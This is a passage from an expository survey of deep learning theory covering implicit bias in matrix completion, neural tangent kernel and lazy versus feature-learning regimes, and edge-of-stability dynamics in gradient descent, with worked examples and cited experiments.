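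The assumptions are strict: the inputs must be uncorrelated and of equal variance, the learning rate small enough for training to approximate gradient flow, and the starting weights lined up with the components of the task so that each component evolves separately. Saxe and colleagues relaxed the last condition in simulations, and the formula was still a reasonable approximation for small random starting weights. It also roughly matched a nonlinear network trained on 32 artificial objects with a tree-like family structure, though they warned that this agreement probably depends on the problem.

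Arora and colleagues derived a related law for N layers. If the gradient is equally strong for two singular values, each changes at a rate proportional to its size raised to the power 2 − 2/N. With one layer, singular values of 0.01 and 1 change equally fast. With two layers, the smaller one changes 100 times more slowly, and with three, about 460 times more slowly. They observed the predicted pattern on both artificial matrices and 10,000 real film ratings, and deeper networks produced larger gaps between strong and weak components.

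The components of an incomplete table aren't known in advance, so Saxe and colleagues' solution doesn't apply directly to matrix completion. Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, showed what replaces it for two symmetric factors. From tiny starting weights, gradient flow behaves like a greedy procedure:

1. Start from the zero matrix and add one small component in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.
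2. Train until the loss stops falling, at a fit that no nearby matrix of the same rank improves on.
3. If the fit isn't exact, add another component and repeat.

Training spends longer at each stage when the starting weights are smaller. The proof for the first stage assumes little more than a unique best direction, but the proof for later stages needs further technical assumptions. In tests on 20 by 20 matrices of rank 3 with 30% of the entries visible, gradient descent followed the greedy path more closely as the starting weights were made smaller.

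Li and colleagues used the result to refute the nuclear-norm conjecture. Their counterexample is a symmetric 4 by 4 table in which only three distinct cells are visible, with values 1, 100 and 100. The exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm has rank 2 and a norm of 400. Gradient flow instead reaches a fit of rank 1 with a norm of 20,002, and puts 10,000 in a hidden cell where the other solution has 1. A greedy procedure isn't guaranteed to find the lowest possible rank, so "lowest rank" only approximately describes what training does.

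### A table on which every norm grows

The refutation left open whether some other norm might work. In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (Razin and Cohen, 2020), a table with a single hidden entry rules out all of them at once:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | x (hidden) | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0 |

The singular values always multiply to 1 and differ by |x|, so we can calculate everything else from x:

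| x | Singular values | Nuclear norm | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.62 and 0.62 | 2.24 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 10.1 and 0.099 | 10.2 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 100.01 and 0.01 | 100.02 | 1.001 |

Every exact fit has rank 2, but its effective rank falls towards 1 as x grows. Keeping any norm small requires keeping x bounded, so a method can't do that while also driving the effective rank towards 1.

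Razin and Cohen proved that gradient flow often sends x to infinity. The determinant is the product of the two diagonal entries minus the product of the other two, so every exact fit has a determinant of x·0 − 1·1 = −1. If the network's starting matrix has a positive determinant, which happens with probability one half for the usual random starts, and the layers start out balanced in size, the determinant stays positive throughout training. The network can therefore never reach an exact fit. It can only approach one by putting a small number ε in place of the visible zero and making x larger than about 1/ε. When the loss has fallen to 0.0001, x must be at least about 70 in size.

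The example also works when that cell is only close to zero. If its value is 0.01, an exact fit has a positive determinant only when x is above 100, whereas the nuclear norm is smallest when x is close to zero. In simulations, x grew as the loss fell, and it grew most in deeper networks with small learning rates and small starting weights. All the runs followed the same curve at first, then left it at different points, after which x grew less. The theorem covers only half of the random starts in a tiny linear problem. That is enough to refute a general claim that training minimises a norm, but not to establish how often norms give the wrong prediction in larger networks.

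### The size of the starting weights

In some models training does minimise a norm, but which norm depends on a setting that most statements of the theory send to zero or infinity. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, studied a linear predictor in which each coefficient is a difference of two squares, βᵢ = aᵢ² − bᵢ². All the weights a and b start at the same value α. Every coefficient is then zero at the start, so the network computes the same function whatever α is. But if gradient flow reaches an exact fit, it is the one that minimises

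Q(β) = α² Σ q(βᵢ/α²), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2)

For small z, q(z) is close to z²/4, so a large α leads to the solution with the smallest ℓ2 norm (ordinary length). For large z, q(z) grows roughly as |z| ln|z|, and as α shrinks to zero, training approaches the solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute coefficients. Minimising that norm favours solutions with few non-zero coefficients.

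Take a single training example with input (2, 1) and answer 2:

| Starting weight α | β₁ | β₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Towards infinity | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.01 |
| Towards zero | 1 | 0 |

All five solutions fit the example perfectly. But for a new input (0, 1), the prediction is β₂, which ranges from 0.40 to 0 depending on a number that has no effect on the initial function.

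The difference can decide whether a network generalises. Woodworth and colleagues show that if only r of d inputs matter, the ℓ1 solution needs on the order of r log d examples, while the ℓ2 solution needs on the order of d. With 5 relevant inputs out of 10,000, that is roughly 50 examples against 10,000, up to constant factors.

A theorem about the limit α → 0 may not describe any practical training run. In this two-layer model, α sometimes has to be exponentially small before the ℓ1 description is accurate. If the training input in the example is (1.1, 1) instead of (2, 1), α has to be about 10⁻¹¹ before β₂ falls to a hundredth of β₁. Such small weights also take a long time to grow. With three or more layers, α can be much larger, which may be why Arora and colleagues saw a clear benefit from depth. Woodworth and colleagues also tested nonlinear networks and found that standard starting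 weights lie close to the edge of the lazy regime (the subject of the next section), so neither the small-α limit nor the lazy limit describes them well.

They also showed that training does not always find the exact fit closest to the starting weights. It does in ordinary linear regression. Here, the closest fit matches the gradient flow solution in both limits but differs from it between them.

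### Taking the supposed cause away

These theories all assume that some feature of the optimiser causes good generalisation. One can test this by removing the feature and checking whether the network still generalises.

Many researchers attributed good generalisation to the noise from estimating gradients on small random batches. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, eliminated this noise by computing every gradient on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. With default settings, the ResNet-18 neither trained nor generalised well. They then trained for more steps, clipped large gradients and added explicit regularisation, including a penalty on gradient size that theorists had derived to imitate the average effect of small batches. Validation accuracy rose to 95.68%, comparable to a strong small-batch baseline. Random data augmentation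 still added noise in that run, but accuracy stayed above 95% when they fixed the augmented images in advance. Without any augmentation, the full-batch network reached 89.17%, against 90.07% for well-tuned small batches.

So batch noise isn't necessary, at least for this architecture and data set. But the experiment replaced an implicit regulariser with an explicit one, so it doesn't show that a network can do without regularisation. It also still used gradient descent, so any tendency of gradient descent to learn strong components first was still present.

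In 2023 Chiang and colleagues removed gradient descent as well. They drew weights at random until a network classified every training example correctly, a method they called Guess and Check. The accepted networks seemed to generalise about as well as trained ones with a similar normalised loss. They concluded that generalisation comes mainly from the architecture and that the optimiser's bias is secondary, because good solutions occupy far more of the weight space than bad ones.

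Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and traced much of the agreement to the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. Weights that large produce large outputs, so the loss is already tiny when the network first fits its training data. The gradients then almost vanish, and training nearly stops. Random sampling is unaffected because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network without bias terms never changes its classifications.

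Peleg and Hein took 16 images of the digits 0 and 7 and collected 2,000 fitting networks for each method:

| Method | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | 82.8% |
| Gradient descent, weights between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| Gradient descent, standard starting weights | 96.3% |

With standard starting weights, gradient descent made fewer than a quarter as many errors as random sampling. The original comparison varied the optimiser but kept a setting that worsened gradient descent's results. Still, random sampling's 82.8% accuracy is far above the 50% expected from guessing, so the architecture and the requirement to fit 16 images account for a good deal of the accuracy.

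Peleg and Hein then changed the size of the networks. Making them wider improved the trained networks but hardly affected the sampled ones, so they attribute the benefit of width to the optimiser. Making them deeper harmed both to a similar extent, which suggests that the harm in these experiments came from the architecture rather than from gradient descent.

The small scale of these experiments is a serious limitation. A random labelling matches 16 two-class examples about once in 65,000 attempts, and 50 examples about once in 10¹⁵. Networks don't label images entirely at random, but the number of attempts needed still grows exponentially with the number of examples. Nobody can run this test on the whole of CIFAR-10, where the relative influence of optimiser and architecture could be different.

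### From linear to nonlinear networks

Simon and colleagues regard the greedy, low-rank order of learning as the consistent lesson of work on deep linear networks. They write that small starting weights, greater depth, noisier batches and an explicit penalty on squared weights all strengthen it. Engineers can change all four, so the theory at least predicts the direction of an effect. Some theorists also think the order helps generalisation by separating signal from noise. In Saxe and colleagues' equation, stopping training at the right time would keep the strong components and leave out the weak ones, but it would also leave out any real pattern that is weaker than the noise.

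Some evidence suggests a similar tendency in nonlinear networks. Razin and Cohen extended their experiments from matrices to tensors (arrays with more than two dimensions), which correspond to a particular kind of nonlinear network. Gradient descent again tended to find solutions of low tensor rank. They suggest that a suitable notion of rank may explain generalisation more widely, but someone would first have to define one for the networks people use in practice.

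The order of learning has therefore carried over to nonlinear networks, at least in outline, while the idea that training minimises a single norm failed even in linear ones. This may be partly because the order of learning is visible during an ordinary training run, whereas the norm results describe where training ends in the limit of vanishing or enormous starting weights. Still, "simple components first" is a much weaker statement for a network trained on photographs than for the one Saxe and colleagues solved. In their network, the singular values of the data determine in advance what the components are and when the network will learn each of them. There is no agreed list of components for photographs or text.

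## Do infinitely wide networks behave like real ones?

In Woodworth and colleagues' model, large starting weights led to the lazy regime, in which a network behaves as a linear function of its weights. Infinite width can have the same effect. In 2018 theorists found that they could solve the equations for training an infinitely wide network of any depth, even one with nonlinear layers, and a lot of later theory built on this result. But the hidden layers of such a network barely change during training, while those of successful image networks change a good deal. This mismatch came more from a scaling factor the theorists had chosen than from infinite width itself.

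### The neural tangent kernel

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, followed a network's outputs during training instead of its weights. Suppose the weights start at θ₀ and move only a little. Then, to first order,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

where ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how fast the output for x changes with each weight. The right-hand side is linear in the weights, although it can still be a complicated function of x.

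Now let gradient flow minimise the squared loss ½Σ(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)². The weights change at the rate −Σ ∇f(xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), so the output for any input x changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), with K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

The neural tangent kernel (NTK), K, measures how far training on one input moves the output for another. If x′ is the only training example, K(x′, x′) is 1 and K(x, x′) is 0.8, then training that raises the output for x′ by 0.1 also raises the output for x by 0.08.

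This equation holds for any network under gradient flow, but it is usually intractable because K depends on the weights and changes with them. If K stays fixed, the equation is linear and training amounts to kernel regression, an older and well-understood method. The final prediction is then

f(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X))

where X stands for the training inputs, y for their answers and f₀ for the outputs before training. A fixed kernel also determines the pace of learning. The errors on the training set split into patterns, the eigenvectors of K, and each pattern shrinks at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue. For 512 handwritten digits, Jacot and colleagues found a largest eigenvalue of 0.0457 and a second of 0.00108. The first pattern, which is close to an equal error on every image, therefore disappears about 42 times faster than the second.

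### Why the kernel stays fixed

A network with one hidden layer of n neurons shows why K stops changing as the width grows. Write it as

f(x) = (1/√n) Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ · x)

where σ is the nonlinear function and all the weights start as independent random numbers of typical size 1. A sum of n terms with random signs has a typical size of √n, so the factor 1/√n keeps the initial output at about the same size for every width. The kernel of this network is

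K(x, x′) = (1/n) Σⱼ [σ(wⱼ·x) σ(wⱼ·x′) + aⱼ² σ′(wⱼ·x) σ′(wⱼ·x′) x·x′]

This is an average over neurons, so by the law of large numbers it approaches the same value for every random start.

The kernel also hardly changes during training. The output's derivative with respect to any one weight is of order 1/√n, so each weight moves by only about 1/√n while the network fits its data. That movement changes one neuron's contribution to the output by about 1/√n × 1/√n, or 1/n, but the changes in all n neurons push the output in the same direction and add up to a change of order 1. With 10,000 neurons, weights of size 1 move by about 0.01, so the kernel, which averages over neurons, barely moves either. Jacot and colleagues proved both results for fully connected networks of any depth, with a fixed training set and layers that become infinitely wide one after another.

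A higher learning rate doesn't solve the problem, because moving every weight by order 1 in these directions would change the output by order √n. Changing the factor in front of the sum does:

| | Factor 1/√n | Factor 1/n |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | order 1 | order n |
| Initial output | order 1 | order 1/√n |
| Movement of each weight | order 1/√n | order 1 |
| Resulting change in the output | order 1 | order 1 |
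| Change in the (rescaled) kernel | order 1/√n at most | order 1 |

With the factor 1/n, each derivative is of order 1/n, and the larger learning rate compensates. Each of the n neurons still changes the output by about 1/n, but its own weights now change substantially. In both columns, the network fits its data as the width goes to infinity, but it learns features only in the second.

In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) gave the more general rule that a network with factor α(n) becomes lazy whenever n·α(n) grows without limit. That product is √n when the factor is 1/√n, and stays at 1 when the factor is 1/n. They also trained networks of increasing width with each factor to imitate a three-neuron network on 100-dimensional inputs. As the width grew, the test loss was high with 1/√n but stayed near zero with 1/n.

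Theorists had a good reason for choosing 1/√n, since it mimics how engineers set starting weights. Chizat and colleagues note that very wide networks with more than two layers need roughly this scale if their starting weights are independent with mean zero, because otherwise the initial gradients explode or vanish. But the factor also determined how the network would learn, a choice that Chizat and colleagues say theorists often made implicitly.

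### Agreement during training

The first tests supported the theory. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) proved in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* that the outputs of a network of large width n stay within order 1/√n of those of its linearised version throughout training, if the learning rate is below a critical value. In their experiments on networks with three hidden layers, trained on 128 handwritten digits, the relative change in the first and last layers' weights fell as 1/√n, and the change in the kernel fell nearly as fast as 1/n.

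The linearised model closely tracked both the loss and the outputs for individual images when the real network had five hidden layers of width 2,048 and was trained on 256 small photographs. It also matched a type of convolutional network popular in computer vision, with 1,024 channels per layer, trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. Lee and colleagues suggested that a surprising number of realistic networks might behave like their linearised models.

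However, they had used learning rates small enough for training to approximate gradient flow, and they found that the linearised model's error grew with the size of the training set. They could offset this by making the network wider, but what counts as a large width then depends on the amount of data, much as what counts as a small learning rate depends on the sharpness.

### Accuracy at finite and infinite width

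If the limit described real networks well, infinite and finite networks should also have similar test accuracy. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) compared them on CIFAR-10 for three architectures. One was fully connected, with three layers of width 2,048. The other two were convolutional, with eight layers of 512 channels, and differed only in the last step. One passed on the features at every position in the image, and the other averaged them over all positions (global average pooling).

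With small learning rates and no regularisation, the infinite versions of the first two architectures were more accurate than the finite ones. Averaging the predictions of several finite fully connected networks closed the gap, so much of their disadvantage came from their random starting weights. The third architecture, which used pooling, was the most accurate of the three, and its finite version was more accurate than its infinite one.

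Several ordinary training practices that the theory leaves out widened the difference between finite and infinite networks. Large learning rates and weight decay made finite networks stop matching infinite ones even at large widths, and mostly improved the finite networks. Weight decay alone added one to two percentage points. In the convolutional network without pooling, combining weight decay with early stopping added 10 to 15 points, enough to overtake the infinite version.

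If training adjusts only the last layer of an infinitely wide network, the result is also a kernel method, with a simpler kernel than the full NTK. In the 2020 experiments of Lee and colleagues, this simpler kernel usually gave better accuracy, even though the NTK represents training in every layer. Training the earlier layers lazily seems to bring little of the benefit that training them brings in practice.

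### Learning curves

Accuracy at a single training set size can mislead, because two methods may change places as data accumulate. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, therefore compared how fast the error falls. They trained a convolutional network with 64 channels in its first layer to distinguish dogs from horses in realistic synthetic images. They also trained the network's infinite-width kernel and its empirical kernel, which uses the gradients of the actual finite network before training. All three used the same optimiser settings and stopped at the best moment. If the error falls as m^(−β) with m training examples, a larger β means faster improvement:

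| Model | β | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.307 | about 10-fold |
| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | about 26-fold |
| Empirical kernel before training | 0.185 | about 42-fold |

The exponent changed little with width or learning rate. It was 0.276 for a network of width 16 and 0.279 for one of width 1,024, and reducing the learning rate tenfold still gave 0.262. Within this range of widths, making the network 64 times wider did not bring its exponent noticeably closer to the kernel's.

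Vyas and colleagues used the 1/√n scaling throughout, so their networks must approach the kernel as they get wider. They observed this on small training sets. With 1,000 photographs of house numbers, the network's error first fell and then rose towards that of the infinite kernel as the width increased to 4,096. Engineers usually find that wider networks generalise better, but a theory of this limit predicts that the improvement will eventually reverse for such tasks.

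The lazy description did hold at the start of training. For about 140 batches, or half a pass through 64,000 images, the network and its initial empirical kernel had similar errors. Their errors then diverged, and a kernel extracted from the partly trained network kept improving.

These experiments used two-class image tasks, partly because kernels require a lot of computation. They show that the infinite-width kernel can get the rate of learning wrong in a realistic setting, but not how often it does. Theoretical work supports this finding. Simon and colleagues report proofs that nonlinear networks need fewer examples than kernel methods for certain tasks with Gaussian inputs, because the networks can learn which features matter.

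### Methods built on the theory

Researchers have also used the NTK to design or justify methods. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi, 2023) tested the NTK's predictions in three areas and found that they failed in each.

The first was optimisation. Close to the kernel regime, the squared loss is nearly quadratic, so natural gradient descent, which takes curvature into account, should converge quickly. A theorem guarantees this if the kernel matrix is invertible and the network's gradients change little near the starting weights. Wenger and colleagues checked both conditions for a two-layer network with 16 training points. A width of about 500 was enough for the first, but even a width of 10 million did not meet the second. According to the theory, the instability falls only as the sixth root of the width, so halving it takes 64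 times as many neurons. For a practical convolutional network and 400 photographs, the measured instability was many orders of magnitude too large. (The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so natural gradient descent could still work well without them.)

The second area was uncertainty. In a bandit problem, a program repeatedly chooses an action and observes only that action's reward, so it has to balance trying uncertain actions against repeating good ones. One algorithm sets this balance with a formula from NTK theory. At realistic widths, the formula made the program explore so much that it often did no better than choosing at random, and raising the width from 100 to 1,024 made no visible difference. A small constant worked best. The algorithm's inventors had also used a constant in their experiments, instead of the value for which they had proved their guarantee.

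The third was forgetting, the loss of accuracy on old tasks when a network trains on new ones. Lazy networks should forget less because their weights hardly move. Wenger and colleagues confirmed this for shallow networks on rotated digits. Wider convolutional networks also seemed to forget less, but only when training on each task stopped early, and mainly because they had learned less. When trained fully on each task, wider networks did not forget less, and their weights still moved a long way.

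### Making one network lazy

These comparisons don't show whether practical networks do better because they learn features or because they differ from the limit in some other way. Chizat and colleagues tested this more directly by making the same finite network lazy. They multiplied its output by a constant α, divided the loss by α², and subtracted the initial output so that the output started at zero. If α is 1,000, a weight has to move only about a thousandth as far to produce the same change in the output, so the first-order expansion stays accurate. The architecture, the number of weights and the functions the network can represent stay the same.

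They trained VGG-11, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 with values of α from 1 to 10 million. Accuracy fell substantially as α grew and then levelled off, as one would expect once the network has become linear. In a second experiment they made the networks seven or eight times wider and compared ordinary training with α = 10 million:

| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
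| Wide VGG-11, ordinary training | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| Wide VGG-11, lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Wide ResNet, ordinary training | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| Wide ResNet, lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% |

Laziness clearly did harm here, but part of the gap of 28 to 34 points in test accuracy comes from slow optimisation. The lazy networks failed to fit their training data, although they had more than enough weights to do so. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning, in which some of the kernel's eigenvalues are so small that the corresponding errors take extremely long to disappear. Lee and colleagues met the same problem in 2020 with a linearised pooling network, which had not reached 90% training accuracy after more than 10 million steps. Fixed features do not always perform this badly, and two other methods that learn no features reached 82.3% and 84.2%. Those results are still well below ordinary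 training, and feature learning also did better in the learning-curve experiments, where the networks did fit their training data.

The experiment shows that a network of fixed size can be lazy or learn features, depending on a single multiplier. Large width is therefore not necessary for laziness, and the calculation with the factor 1/n shows that it isn't sufficient either. This is why the scaling was the decisive assumption in the NTK theorem. Making the width finite while keeping the scaling would correct a less important assumption, even though infinite width usually comes first in lists of the theorem's unrealistic assumptions.

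### Limits that include feature learning

Some theorists kept infinite width but changed the scaling factor to 1/n. The hidden layer then behaves like a large population in which no single neuron has much effect, and the distribution of the neurons' weights changes during training according to a partial differential equation. Physicists call this kind of description a mean-field theory, and in 2018 several groups derived one for networks with one hidden layer. Yang and Hu, among others, later extended the idea to networks of any depth. Their scaling rules also help engineers choose learning rates for large models (µP, in a later section). According to Simon and colleagues, it is now widely accepted that infinitely wide networks can learn features.

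But the kernel now changes during training, so the equation for the outputs is no longer linear and the simple formula for the final prediction no longer applies. Theorists can still solve special cases, such as Gaussian inputs with a target that depends on only a few input directions.

Others kept the 1/√n scaling and treated finite width as a correction. They write the trained network as a series,

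f = f⁽⁰⁾ + f⁽¹⁾/n + …

where f⁽⁰⁾ is the infinite-width solution and each later term accounts for more of the change in the kernel. Infinite width is then a heuristic assumption in Musgrave's sense. In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, Roberts, Yaida and Hanin develop such an expansion, with the ratio of depth to width as the small quantity.

The series gives a rate of convergence, which a limit theorem alone does not. In *Asymptotics of Wide Convolutional Neural Networks*, Andreassen and Dyer (2020) predicted that the difference in test loss between a finite convolutional network and its linearised version shrinks as 1/n, where n is the width, so doubling the width halves the difference. They confirmed this for networks with four hidden layers trained on 200 photographs of aeroplanes and cars. The finite network had the lower loss after 280 training steps and the linearised one had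 the lower loss after 10,000, but the difference shrank at the predicted rate in both cases. From the rate alone, an engineer can therefore work out how quickly width stops mattering, but not whether a narrower network would do better or worse. In other tests, with only 20 training images, the change in the kernel scaled as n to a power between −0.71 and −1.15, where the predicted power was −1.

Corrections of this kind work when the first few terms are enough. Vyas and colleagues doubt that they are enough for practical networks. Some versions of the theory let the kernel change but fix the higher-order quantities that govern its change at their initial values. Vyas and colleagues found that those quantities also changed significantly, and that a model built from their initial values did not match the real network's performance. They also argue that, for training sets of practical size,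 the expansions need much wider networks than engineers use.

In the same experiments, networks with the lazy scaling still learned features at widths of up to 1,024. The kernel theorem assumes a fixed training set as the width goes to infinity, so it applies when the width is much larger than the number of examples. In practice, the number of examples is usually much larger. The scaling determines which limit a network approaches, but with enough data, even a network with the lazy scaling can be far from its limit.

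### Where linearisation still works

The lazy description remains useful when the weights need to change only a little, as they do early in training or when the training set is small. It may also be useful for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a language model adjusts weights that already encode a great deal about text to suit a narrower task. Simon and colleagues cite evidence from Malladi and colleagues (2023) and Ren and Sutherland (2025) that such fine-tuning happens in a nearly linear regime.

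An experiment by Vyas and colleagues suggests why a linear description could succeed there after failing for training from scratch. They used the empirical kernel of a fully trained image network to fit the same training data from the beginning, and it performed about as well as the network. So a fixed kernel can be adequate once the network has learned its features, but NTK theory takes the kernel from the random starting weights and can't explain how training produced the better one. The kernels kept improving as the networks were trained on more images, up to about a million.

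If fine-tuning works in the same way, the pretrained model supplies a good kernel and the new task requires only a small change to the model's weights. That can't be true of all fine-tuning, since high learning rates damaged CLIP's features in Andriushchenko and colleagues' experiments. For a particular model and task, engineers can test the assumption by training the linearised model alongside the real one and comparing their outputs, as Lee and colleagues did in 2019.

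## Does optimisation theory describe how networks are trained?

Optimisation theory studies how methods such as gradient descent reduce a loss. Its best-known guarantee, like the linearised description of wide networks, assumes a small learning rate. Full-batch training, which computes every gradient on the whole training set, usually stops meeting this condition at any practical speed, but the loss falls anyway. Other parts of the theory concern convex losses, which are bowl-shaped, meaning that a straight line between two points on the surface never passes below it. Some methods that are provably faster on convex losses gave deep networks no benefit, but a bound for convex losses predicted good learning-rate schedules for language models.

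### The descent guarantee

Suppose the curvature of the loss is at most ℓ in every direction and at every setting of the weights. One step of gradient descent then gives a loss of at most

L(θ) − η‖∇L(θ)‖² + (ℓη²/2)‖∇L(θ)‖²

The second term is the reduction that the slope alone would produce, and the third is the most that curvature can take back. Collecting the terms gives the descent lemma:

L(θ(t+1)) ≤ L(θ(t)) − (η(2 − ηℓ)/2) ‖∇L(θ(t))‖²

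If η is below 2/ℓ, every step reduces the loss until the gradient is zero. The guaranteed reduction is largest at η = 1/ℓ, a popular rule for choosing a learning rate.

For a quadratic loss, the limit is exact. In the earlier single-weight example, with a learning rate of 0.01, the weight diverges once the curvature exceeds 200. With many weights, each eigenvector of the Hessian behaves like a separate one-dimensional problem, so training diverges if the curvature along any one of them exceeds the limit.

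### Sharpness rises to the limit

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the sharpness of networks during full-batch training. While sharpness was below 2/η, it tended to keep rising, which they call progressive sharpening. In one run with a learning rate of 0.01, it reached this threshold, 200, and the weights began to swing back and forth by growing amounts along the most curved direction, as the quadratic calculation predicts. About 215 steps later the loss spiked, but training didn't diverge. It continued at what they call the edge of stability, where the sharpness stayed at or just above 200 and the loss fell unevenly from step to step but consistently over longer periods.

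The same behaviour appeared in eleven small architectures trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, each with two loss functions, and in three standard image networks trained on all of CIFAR-10. It also appeared in a transformer trained on Wikipedia text and in deep linear networks trained on Gaussian data. Momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous update to each new one, changes the sharpness limit for a quadratic to (2 + 2β)/η, or 380 for a learning rate of 0.01 and β = 0.9. In the experiments with momentum, sharpness rose to the new limit and levelled off there. The quadratic approximation therefore predicts where instability begins, although its prediction of what happens next is wrong.

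An engineer could stay within the guarantee by using a smaller learning rate, but training can then be very slow. When Cohen and colleagues approximated gradient flow on a VGG image network, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To stay below the limit throughout, the learning rate would have to be less than 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps, compared with 329 steps at a learning rate of 0.16. Setting the learning rate at every step to one over the current sharpness, as the descent lemma suggests, also did worse than keeping it fixed at one over the initial sharpness.

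There are exceptions:

- Sharpness rises little in shallow or very wide networks, or on easy data. In the infinite-width limit of NTK theory it doesn't rise at all.
- With the logistic loss and its multi-class version, cross-entropy, sharpness often drops near the end of training. The curvature of the logistic loss on an example is p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives the correct label. It falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so the growth in margins flattens the loss.
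- With small random batches, sharpness doesn't settle at any value that the learning rate alone determines, though higher learning rates and smaller batches both lower it.

The last exception matters most in practice, because engineers almost never use full batches.

The descent lemma remains true. Engineers adapt the learning rate to the curvature, but during training the learning rate also determines how large the curvature becomes. It was therefore a mistake to treat the curvature as a fixed property of the problem. Theorists had made a similar mistake with the norms in the spectral bound.

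### Why training doesn't diverge

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained what keeps the sharpness near the limit. A loss with two weights shows the mechanism:

L(x, y) = ½(200 + y)x² − 50y

We can picture a valley. The weight x is the distance from its floor, and y moves along it. The floor slopes downhill as y increases, but the walls get steeper too, because the curvature along x is 200 + y. With a learning rate of 0.01, the updates are

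x → −(1 + 0.01y)x

y → y + 0.01(50 − x²/2)

Starting from x = 0.1 and y = 0, gradient descent goes through a cycle:

| Step | Curvature along x | Size of x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0.1 |
| 30 | 215 | 0.8 |
| 46 | 221 | 12 |
| 54 | 199 | 41 |
| 61 | 170 | 9 |

1. While x is small, y increases by about 0.5 per step and the walls steepen. This is progressive sharpening.
2. Once the curvature exceeds 200, x changes sign at every step and grows, slowly at first and then quickly.
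3. When x passes 10, x²/2 exceeds 50 and y starts to decrease. High on the walls, the steepest way down leads towards the part of the valley where the walls are less steep.
4. The curvature falls below 200, x shrinks, and the cycle starts again.

For a general loss, x is the displacement along the most curved direction and y is the amount by which the sharpness S exceeds 2/η. The constant 50 becomes α = −∇L·∇S, which measures how strongly ordinary descent increases the sharpness, and x²/2 is multiplied by β = ‖∇S‖². The stabilising term comes from the third-order part of the loss's Taylor expansion, which classical analyses omit because they stop at second order.

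In the two-weight example, training stalls because any progress along the floor steepens the walls. A real network has many other directions in which the loss can fall. Damian and colleagues showed that gradient descent approximately follows the path of a different procedure, which minimises the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. This explains an experiment in which Cohen and colleagues cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 in the middle of training. The sharpness immediately started to rise again, as expected if the learning rate acts as a constraint.

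Damian and colleagues' theorem assumes progressive sharpening, allows only one unstable direction, and covers a limited number of steps. Several of these conditions can be measured, unlike many of the assumptions in earlier sections, and they checked them on real networks. Their equations closely predicted the loss and sharpness of small networks trained on images and of a two-layer transformer trained on film reviews. With the logistic loss, one condition sometimes failed and they needed a more general version of the equations.

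Other theorists have sought full proofs for simpler functions. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) constructed one such function and proved that training on it ends with a sharpness just below 2/η. The proof covers only a toy function, but they designed that function to reproduce behaviour that others had already measured.

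### Averaging out the oscillation

Training usually pushes several directions to the limit of stability. Their oscillations then interact, often chaotically, which makes the step-by-step equations very hard to analyse. Cohen, Damian and colleagues avoided this problem in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) by predicting only the average path.

With one unstable direction, the displacement x averages to zero over the oscillation, but x² does not. Averaging the gradient therefore leaves an extra term, and the smoothed weights follow

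dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

where σ² is the average of x². We don't need the details of the oscillation to find σ². Since the sharpness stays near 2/η, the oscillations must on average cancel the progressive sharpening, which requires σ² = 2α/β. In the valley example that is 100. The curvature gains 0.5 per step and loses 0.01·x²/2, so it can only hover around 200 if x² averages 100.

Cohen and colleagues call this equation the central flow. When several directions are unstable, a covariance matrix replaces σ², and similar conditions determine it uniquely. When no direction is unstable, the extra term is zero and the central flow equals gradient flow. Treating the learning rate as infinitely small is therefore often a sound negligibility assumption until the sharpness reaches 2/η, but a bad one afterwards.

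The central flow predicts three quantities that experimenters can measure during training: the path of the smoothed weights, the size of the oscillations in each unstable direction, and the smoothed training loss. The predicted smoothed loss is the loss on the central flow plus the total variance of the oscillations divided by η. In 2024 Cohen and colleagues tested these predictions on six architectures, including a ResNet, a vision transformer and a language-style transformer, using a subset of CIFAR-10 and an artificial sorting task. The real weights generally stayed close to the central flow but drifted far from gradient flow.

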